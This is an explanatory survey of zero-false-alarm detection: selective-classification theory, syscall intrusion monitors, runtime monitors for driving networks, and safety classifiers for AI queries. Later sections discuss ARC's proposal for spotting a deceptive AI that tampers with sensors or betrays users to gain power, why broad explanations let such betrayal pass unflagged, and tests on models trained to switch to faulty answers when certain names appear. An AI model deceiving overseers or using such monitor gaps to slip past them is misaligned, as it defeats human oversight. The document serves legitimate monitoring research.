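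For each alarm, the detector can count how many labels would have to be wrong for the input to be normal. Suppose the known anomalies are at 5, 42, 44 and 47 °C, plus the mislabelled reading at 33 °C. For 34 °C to be normal, only the label at 33 °C has to be wrong. For 43 °C to be normal, the labels at 33 and 42 °C must both be wrong. An operator who allows for one wrong label therefore gets alarms from 42 °C upwards, as before the reading at 33 °C was mislabelled. But the detector no longer raises alarms at the cold end, because the reading at 5 °C is the only known anomaly there.

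This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows in advance which input the detector will classify. Balcan and colleagues point out that earlier methods certified only that the attacker could not change the prediction, which might still be wrong. The guarantee still requires the true rule to be in the class of rules the learner considers, and if that class is very flexible, the learner still abstains on most new inputs.

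### Matching the best rule in the class

Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015), in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, assume neither correct labels nor a class that contains the true rule. Let f\* be the rule in the class with the lowest error rate on the whole distribution. They call a selective classifier pointwise-competitive if it gives the same answer as f\* on every input it answers. Their method has three steps:

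1. It finds the rule with the fewest errors on the m training examples.
2. It keeps every rule whose training error rate is at most 2σ higher.
3. It answers only where all these rules agree.

The margin comes from a standard bound on how far training error can differ from true error,

σ = 2√((2d ln(2em/d) + ln(8/δ)) / m),

where d is the VC dimension. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, f\* is among the rules the method keeps, so any unanimous answer matches it.

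But f\* itself can raise false alarms. Suppose heavy-load readings make up 0.05% of all readings, and anomalies between the two normal ranges make up 0.08%. An interval that covers both ranges misses those anomalies, while one that covers only the lower range wrongly flags the heavy-load readings. The second interval makes fewer errors, so it is f\*, and a detector that matches it perfectly would raise 500 false alarms per million readings.

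The margin is also too wide for rare anomalies. With 10,000 examples, one interval and δ = 0.01, the margin 2σ is about 28 percentage points. If anomalies make up 0.1% of inputs, an interval wide enough to call everything normal has an error rate of only 0.1%, so the method keeps it and never raises an alarm. By this formula, ruling out that interval could take about 1.5 billion examples. Wiener and El-Yaniv note that other bounds can replace this one, and a bound designed for low error rates would need far fewer examples.

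To limit abstentions, they assume that any rule almost as accurate as f\* also gives almost the same answers. Specifically, a rule whose error rate exceeds that of f\* by r must disagree with f\* on at most a share β₁r^β₂ of inputs, where β₂ is at most 1. The method then abstains on at most

β₁ · θ · (4σ)^β₂

of inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here θ is the earlier disagreement coefficient, measured from f\* and with new inputs distributed like the training ones. In the best case, β₂ = 1, this limit falls roughly in proportion to 1/√m, so halving it takes about four times as many examples. For single cut-offs θ is 2, and if 10% of labels are wrong at random, β₁ is 1.25. With a million examples and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 12% of inputs, compared with 0.013% when every label is correct.

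The method can test each input with two training runs. The first finds the rule with the fewest training errors, and the second finds the best rule that gives the input the opposite label from the first. The difference between the two rules' training error rates is the input's "disbelief index", and the method answers only if this index is above 2σ. Both runs are easy for linear classifiers when the labels are correct, but when some are wrong, finding the linear rule with the fewest errors is computationally hard in general, and finding the best one that gives the input a particular label is hard even to approximate.

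Wiener and El-Yaniv therefore used support vector machines as a substitute, so the guarantee no longer holds. They trained the machines on 100 examples from each of six medical datasets and ranked test cases by the disbelief index. On five datasets, this gave fewer errors than the usual ranking by distance from the decision boundary. On the Pima dataset, the error rate with the usual ranking never fell below 8%, however often the classifier abstained, while with the disbelief index it fell steadily to zero as abstentions increased. These were overall error rates, so the experiment doesn't show how many alarms would be false.

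### Wrong labels in a stream

*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* applies the same idea to a stream where an adversary can insert inputs. Each label is wrong with a fixed probability η below 1/2. The thesis covers only single cut-offs, and the learner must be given η and the distribution of the random inputs.

The learner divides the temperatures on which its remaining cut-offs disagree into three equally probable parts. It waits until M inputs have fallen in the middle part, then discards every cut-off whose error rate on them exceeds the lowest by more than a margin Δ. The thesis sets M = 16 ln T/(1 − 2η)² for a stream of T inputs, and Δ = (1 − 2η)/2. According to the thesis, the learner then makes on average at most one more error than the true rule. For a million inputs with 10% of labels wrong, the bound on the average number of abstentions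 on random inputs is about 28,000, compared with 29 when all labels are correct.

The proof of the limit on abstentions has a gap. It assumes that the learner almost always discards a cut-off that disagrees with the true one on just over half of the M inputs. The error rate of such a cut-off exceeds the true one's by barely more than Δ on average, so the learner may keep it about half the time. Halving Δ and doubling M fixes this and raises the limit to about 49,000 abstentions.

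*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* allows the adversary to choose every label as well. It covers many more classes, including linear classifiers and some neural networks, and the learner does not need to know the distribution. In one setting, the number of errors beyond the best rule's and the number of abstentions on random inputs are each at most on the order of T^(2/3) for T inputs. For a million inputs, that is about 10,000 of each, ignoring constants and logarithms. If only ten of those inputs are anomalous, this limit does not guarantee that any alarm is correct.

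### Almost no false alarms

Kalai, Kanade and Mansour's reliable agnostic learning treats the two kinds of error differently. Take all the rules in the class that raise no false alarms under the true distribution, and let opt be the lowest share of inputs that any of them misses. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must find a rule for which

- false alarms make up at most a share ε of all inputs, and
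- missed anomalies make up at most opt + ε.

This works well when the class is too narrow. In the heavy-load example, an interval raises no false alarms only if it covers both normal ranges. The learner therefore misses the anomalies between them, but can still detect those above 60 °C.

For one interval, the learner can take the smallest interval that contains every normal example and flag everything outside it. With n normal examples, it flags on average at most 2/(n + 1) of new normal readings, or about 100 per million when n is 20,000. If the normal examples reach only 30 °C, the learner flags 31 °C, but the half rule would not. The guarantee holds only if future inputs follow the same distribution as the examples.

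The guarantee also tolerates normal inputs mislabeled as anomalous, but not anomalies mislabeled as normal. A rule that raises no alarm on mislabeled normal inputs just appears to miss more anomalies. If a random 1% of all anomalies are labeled "normal", however, every rule that detects anything appears to raise false alarms. Only a detector that never raises an alarm then meets the standard, so the definition no longer requires the learner to detect anything.

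The computational cost depends on the class. *Reliable Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2024) notes that, for a given input distribution, reliable learning is never much harder than agnostic learning, which aims for the fewest errors of any kind. It can be much easier:

- **Any of certain warning lamps means a fault.** The learner crosses off every lamp that was lit in a normal example, and raises an alarm if any other lamp is lit. *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning* shows that this class takes only polynomial time.
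- **More than half of certain lamps mean a fault.** The same paper gives an algorithm whose running time grows roughly as 2^√n for n lamps, when no known agnostic method was much faster than 2ⁿ.
- **All of certain features mean an intrusion.** The closure algorithm learns these login rules easily if there is only one list of features. If different kinds of intrusion have different lists, a reliable learner must find a single list that catches many intrusions and no normal sessions. A fast method would also solve a problem in learning theory that had been open since 1984 when Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, discussed it.

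Finding a good linear classifier is computationally hard even with very well-behaved data. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, consider Gaussian inputs and boundaries through the origin, so every rule flags half of all inputs. The aim is to minimize the share of those alarms that are false. Assuming that Learning With Errors, a problem used in cryptography, is hard, they prove that no polynomial-time method can always come within 1/(log d)^(1/2 + c) of the lowest possible share, for any c > 0, where d is the number of features. They also cite their earlier algorithm, which achieves the square root of the lowest share, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, if 1% of the best rule's alarms are false, about 10% of the alarms from the algorithm's rule are false.

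### The link with PQ learning

Kalai and Kanade prove that a class is reliably learnable in polynomial time if and only if it is PQ-learnable in polynomial time. PQ learning allows new inputs to come from a different distribution than the training data, but requires correct labels and a class that contains the true rule. Reliable learning drops those two requirements but assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data.

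A PQ learner can be turned into a reliable one by giving it the examples labeled "normal" as training data and those labeled "anomalous" as a batch of new inputs with hidden labels. The reliable learner flags whatever the PQ learner rejects or classifies as anomalous. The PQ learner rarely rejects or misclassifies inputs that resemble its training data, so there are few false alarms. Any rule that raises no false alarms fits the training data perfectly, so the best such rule can serve as the true rule. The PQ learner's predictions on the batch rarely disagree with that rule, which limits the number of missed anomalies.

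In the other direction, Kalai and Kanade's algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, uses a reliable learner to decide what to reject:

1. It trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples, and sets aside the inputs that this classifier calls normal.
2. Among these, it gives every new input the label "anomalous", and leaves the training labels as they are.
3. It asks the reliable learner for a region that contains many new inputs but almost no normal training inputs, and rejects everything in that region.
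4. It repeats the search until the region it finds contains few of the remaining new inputs.

It then does the same for the inputs that the classifier calls anomalous, with the labels reversed. The search cannot stop while many of the remaining new inputs are truly anomalous, because the true rule would itself mark out a region containing them and no normal training inputs. Rejectron, by contrast, needs a program that finds the rule with the fewest errors of any kind.

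Parity rules show that noisy labels can matter. Suppose an input is anomalous if an odd number of certain bits are 1. With correct labels, a PQ learner can calculate the label of any input that is a bitwise sum (modulo 2) of training inputs, and reject all others. Yet no fast method was known for learning parities from noisy labels, and several cryptographic systems rely on that problem being hard.

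### Why real classifiers fall short

The practical counterparts of these failures appear in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, which compares real classifiers with an ideal one that ranks all its correct answers ahead of its wrong ones. A classifier that is right on 90% of inputs could then answer 90% of them without error. At 95% coverage, 94.7% of its answers would be correct. The paper calls the difference between this ideal accuracy and the actual one the selective classification gap, and traces it to five sources:

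- noise, which makes some labels impossible to predict from the input
- a model too simple to represent the best rule
- a poor ranking, which puts some wrong answers ahead of correct ones
- random variation in a limited test set
- imperfect training, or new data that differ from the training data.

In experiments on photographs, noisy labels and simple models widened the gap. Temperature scaling, a common way to adjust a network's stated confidence, made it match the network's actual accuracy but hardly changed the gap. Averaging five networks reduced the gap most, because it changed the ranking. Similarly, if an operator can investigate only the 100 highest-scoring inputs a day, rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves the same false alarms.

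The gap counts false alarms and missed anomalies equally, so it is a poor measure of a no-mistake detector. At full coverage the gap is zero for every classifier, even one that calls everything normal. The paper leaves to future work the case where one kind of error is worse than the other.

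## Where has the guarantee been used in practice?

Ruling out false alarms requires knowing for certain what normal data can look like. Engineers rarely know this for machines or photographs, but they can know it for computer programs, because the code determines what a program can do.

### Intrusion alarms derived from a program's code

A program must make a system call, which is a request to the operating system, to open a file, send data over a network or start another program. An intruder who takes over a program usually needs system calls to do any damage, so a detector can compare the program's calls with those its code allows.

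Wagner and Dean proposed a detector of this kind in 2001, working from a program's source code. Giffin, in *Efficient Context Sensitive Intrusion Detection*, starts from the compiled program, so the operator doesn't need the source. The method has two steps:

1. Before the program runs, an analysis follows every possible path through its code and builds a finite state machine, which is a diagram whose arrows are system calls. Every sequence of calls that a correct run can make is a path through this diagram.
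2. While the program runs, the detector follows its calls through the diagram. If the program makes a call for which there is no arrow, the detector raises an alarm.

A correct run never leaves the diagram, so it never causes a false alarm. The method also needs no examples of normal runs, so the operator doesn't have to decide which runs are representative.

But the diagram may contain paths that no correct run can take. If two parts of a program use the same routine, a simple diagram doesn't record which part started it, so a run can enter from one part and return to the other. A push-down automaton would rule this out because it stores where each routine must return, but Giffin describes the most precise models of this type as requiring too much computation to be practical. The detector misses any attack whose calls fit the diagram. Even a perfect diagram would miss an attack that makes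 only calls a correct run could have made.

*Korset* (2008) applies the same idea to Linux and claims "zero false-alarm" detection in its title. A policy that lists what a program may do can be as accurate as the code itself, but writing one by hand is tedious. Korset therefore derives the policy automatically, as a diagram, when the program is compiled. A monitor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, loads the diagram whenever the program starts.

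The guarantee covers only the code the analysis examined. If an update adds a system call and the operator keeps the old diagram, a correct run that makes the new call will raise a false alarm. Giffin also notes that analysing compiled code doesn't suit interpreted languages. For these languages, the compiled program is the interpreter, which must be able to make almost any call a script might request.

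### Translating questions without wrong answers

Khani and colleagues had no code to analyse, so their system for translating English questions into formal queries relies on the unanimity rule. The simplest version adds and subtracts examples. Suppose it has seen the correct queries for "cities in Ohio", "cities in Iowa" and "area of Iowa". It can take the words of the first phrase, remove those of the second and add those of the third to get "area of Ohio". Doing the same with the three queries gives the parts of the new query. If every word always contributes the same parts, the result must be correct. When no combination of examples produces the new question, the system abstains.

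This version made no errors when tested on GeoQuery, a standard set of 880 questions about American geography, with 600 for training and 280 for testing. It found the parts of the query for 70% of the test questions. For 84% of those, there was only one way to assemble the parts, so it produced a complete query for 59% of the test questions. The best ordinary system at the time had a precision and recall of 91.1%.

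On 280 questions, this means about 165 correct answers and no wrong ones, compared with about 255 correct and 25 wrong for the ordinary systems. Khani and colleagues caution that the figures are not quite comparable, because those systems used more hand-designed features. They suggest using their system to certify the answers it can and leaving the rest to another system or a person.

The proof does not guarantee the perfect test score, because the real questions broke its assumptions. For example, "largest" means "longest" for a river but "biggest" for a city. Khani and colleagues dealt with this by treating pairs of neighbouring words as units. They also discarded training examples that did not fit the model, and accepted only arrangements of query parts that had appeared in training. A new question may need a different arrangement. By the earlier formula for error-free trials, 165 correct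 answers show with 95% confidence only that the error rate on similar questions is below about 1.8%.

The guarantee can also hold when some labels are wrong. If at most k query parts in the training data are wrong, the system can keep every translation table that contradicts the data in at most k places and answer only where all of them agree. When Khani and colleagues increased the number of errors in artificial data, precision stayed at 100% but the system answered less often. For comparison, they tested a method that fits a single table to the artificial data and abstains when its outputs are further than a set threshold from whole numbers. This method gave some wrong answers at every threshold when the training examples were chosen to make it do badly.

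### Monitors for neural networks

Self-driving cars use neural networks to interpret camera images, and these networks are unreliable on images unlike their training data. A runtime monitor checks each image while the car is driving and warns if it looks unfamiliar. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, builds a monitor that provably never warns about an image close enough to a training image.

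An ordinary monitor of this type records the lowest and highest value of each neuron in one layer during training, and raises an alarm if a new image pushes any neuron outside its range. If a neuron's values ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, a slight change in the light might push it to 0.95 and cause a false alarm. Cheng calculates how far the neuron's value could move if every pixel of a training image changed by up to some amount Δ. If it could range from 0.1 to 1.0, the monitor uses that wider range. It then can't raise an alarm on any image that differs from a training image by at most Δ in every pixel.

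This proof covers less than the unanimity rule's. An alarm shows that the image is not close to any training image, but the image may still be normal.

Cheng tried the monitors on a laboratory race track. The best ordinary monitor raised false alarms on 0.62% of normal images, and the new method cut this to 0.125%. The monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. At ten images a second, 0.125% would still mean a false alarm every 80 seconds. Some other monitors raised no false alarms, but they gave few warnings of any kind.

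*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports no false alarms from a monitor called FAME in 100 normal driving scenarios. In 100 difficult ones, FAME caught 29 of the 31 cases in which the driving network failed without any sign of an error. The paper attributes the two misses to a gap in the specification that the monitor checks. It calls the absence of false alarms strong evidence of reliability, but its 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate extends to 3.6%. (The earlier formula gives 3% because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side.) At a rate of 3.6%, a car that made ten such trips a week would have a false alarm about every three weeks.

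### Anomalies in how an AI model reaches its output

An AI model can produce a normal-looking output for an abnormal reason. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety, proposed a way to detect this. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. ("ELK" stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a model to reveal what it knows.) The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras.

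ARC's proposal has three steps:

1. Collect trusted cases in which the diamond really did stay in the vault.
2. Explain, in terms of the model's internal calculations, why it predicts a picture of the diamond in those cases.
3. When the model makes the same prediction on a new input, check whether the explanation covers it. If not, flag the input.

A detector like this could ignore a strange input that the model handles in the usual way, and flag an ordinary-looking input that the model handles in an unusual way.

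A large model probably has many reasons for the same prediction, and bad ones may have played a small part even in the trusted cases. ARC therefore chooses a small number ε that is larger than the share of trusted predictions due to bad reasons. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the trusted predictions is "plausibly good". The detector accepts a new input only if every plausibly good set accounts for the model's prediction on it.

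This reverses the half rule, because a single set that fails to account for the input triggers an alarm. The method therefore guards against missed anomalies, and each additional set can only add alarms.

ARC has to limit which partial explanations count. If a partial explanation could include or leave out individual cases at will, then for any new input, some partial explanation would cover almost all the trusted cases but not that input, so the detector would flag everything. ARC wants choosing a partial explanation to be more like picking terms from a sum.

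Even then, normal inputs that depend on rare reasons can cause false alarms. Suppose 1,000 reasons each account for 0.1% of the trusted predictions, and ε is also 0.1%. Any 999 of the reasons account for 99.9% of the predictions, so every such set is plausibly good. Each normal input depends on one reason, and one of these sets lacks that reason, so the detector flags every normal input. With ε at 0.05%, the detector could not leave out any reason, and these false alarms would disappear. ARC gives a similar example with a billion reasons and considers the problem manageable. But a smaller ε is safe only if the trusted data contain even less tampering.

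ARC considers false alarms in new situations more serious. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted cases, the detector may flag a plan in which the AI stops a thief, because the diamond then stays safe for a new reason. A possible remedy uses two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. When the diamond is safe, whether or not a thief came, both sensors give normal readings for that one reason. A thief who takes the diamond has to fool each sensor separately. The detector could look for this difference, but ARC had mostly set the idea aside until it knew more about how the explanations would work.

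### Obstacles to ARC's proposal

A former member of ARC's theory team is pessimistic about the proposal, mainly because nobody knows what the necessary algorithms would look like. ARC has no complete definition of an explanation, and finding explanations for a large model may be impossible in practice.

The former member also expects frequent false alarms, perhaps whenever a thief brings a slightly different drill. Others at ARC expected them only in stranger situations. Without a working algorithm to test, it's hard to tell who is right, or even exactly what they disagree about.

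Another difficulty is that a deceptive AI may betray its users for the same reason it behaved well in training, which is to gain power. A broad explanation, such as "it does whatever gains power", covers both behaviors, so the betrayal isn't flagged. A narrower explanation might catch the betrayal but would also flag many harmless new cases.

ARC hoped to distinguish tampering from harmless novelty by looking for the conflicting sensor readings that half-finished tampering produces. If we remove some of the AI's actions and one camera then shows the diamond while another shows an empty vault, the AI was probably tampering. The former member points out that this test can also raise false alarms. If a thief attacks every camera and the AI defends them all, removing half of the AI's defences also produces conflicting images.

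ARC also studied a simpler problem that avoids the question of what counts as an anomaly. It involves two models, a slow one that is trusted and a fast one that is not. An anomaly is any input on which the fast model gives a different answer than the slow model would, and the detector must find it without running the slow model. The former member doubts that this helps much, because the two models may work in completely different ways. For instance, a slow chess program might search every line of play while a fast one recognises good positions, so there may be no matching parts to compare.

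### Tests on "quirky" language models

Nobody can yet produce the explanations that ARC wants, but researchers have tested simpler detectors that look for unusual activity inside a model. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions in two ways. The models were trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another group, such as Bob. The detector had to flag the Bob-like cases.

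The detectors learned only from trusted cases, which were easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. Johnston and colleagues then tested them on hard questions with 12 new names from each group. Earlier datasets used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by checking whether "Alice" was missing. With more names, detection became harder on almost every task.

Most of the detectors measured how far the model's internal activity was from its activity on the trusted cases. Johnston and colleagues evaluated them by AUROC, the probability that a random anomalous case gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table shows four tasks on which both models had learned the two ways of answering.

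| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. Averaged over tasks, the best detector that learned from trusted cases alone scored 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Detectors that also had access to the unlabelled test cases in advance did somewhat better, with best averages of 0.94 and 0.79. Combining detectors did not help. The detectors based on internal activity made nearly the same distinctions, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between their scores across tasks and layers.

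One result does support ARC's idea. The detectors did about as well on questions where the faulty rule happened to give the correct answer, so they were responding to how the model reached its answer and not just to wrong answers.

These scores are far too low for a detector that must make no mistakes. If the anomaly scores of normal and anomalous cases followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 would catch only about 5% of anomalies at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and even one with an AUROC of 0.99 would catch only about 58%. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses probably require better detectors and tests.

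### False alarm rates of deployed AI classifiers

AI companies also run classifiers to detect dangerous requests, such as attempts to get help with weapons. These are ordinary trained detectors with no proven guarantee, and their false alarms block or downgrade legitimate requests.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a classifier on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). This was a shadow deployment, meaning the classifier's verdicts did not affect users. The classifier flagged 0.05% of queries, or 500 per million.

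Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries but defines it as the share of all queries flagged. The two are nearly the same if almost all flagged queries are harmless. If one query in a million were dangerous and the classifier flagged every dangerous one, about 0.2% of flagged queries would be dangerous.

Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The improvement is smaller in the paper's own comparison, where the previous generation flagged 0.073% of production traffic and the new system flags about a third less. Two intermediate designs flagged even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but they cost more to run and attackers got past them more often.

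Only one of the published results includes a claim of zero false alarms. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it and the US National Nuclear Security Administration had developed a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. On hundreds of synthetic prompts, it detected 94.8% of the concerning ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) also reported this result.

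The classifier's overall accuracy in this test was 96.2%, which implies that about 27% of the prompts were harmless. If there were 500 prompts, about 135 were harmless, and zero false alarms on those would show only that the false-alarm rate on similar prompts was below about 2.2%. Real conversations were also less clear-cut than the synthetic ones. Once deployed, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless.

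For its more capable models, Anthropic deliberately accepts many more false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because misuse could be catastrophic. A less capable model answers the flagged questions instead. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, before the launch the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw this happen on about 8% of tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

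In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut these fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic says that false positives will "inevitably remain", because the classifier still blocks some very probably harmless questions as a safety margin. Anthropic chose a wider margin for cybersecurity in the later Fable 5.1, which is more capable in that field, but still expected fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.
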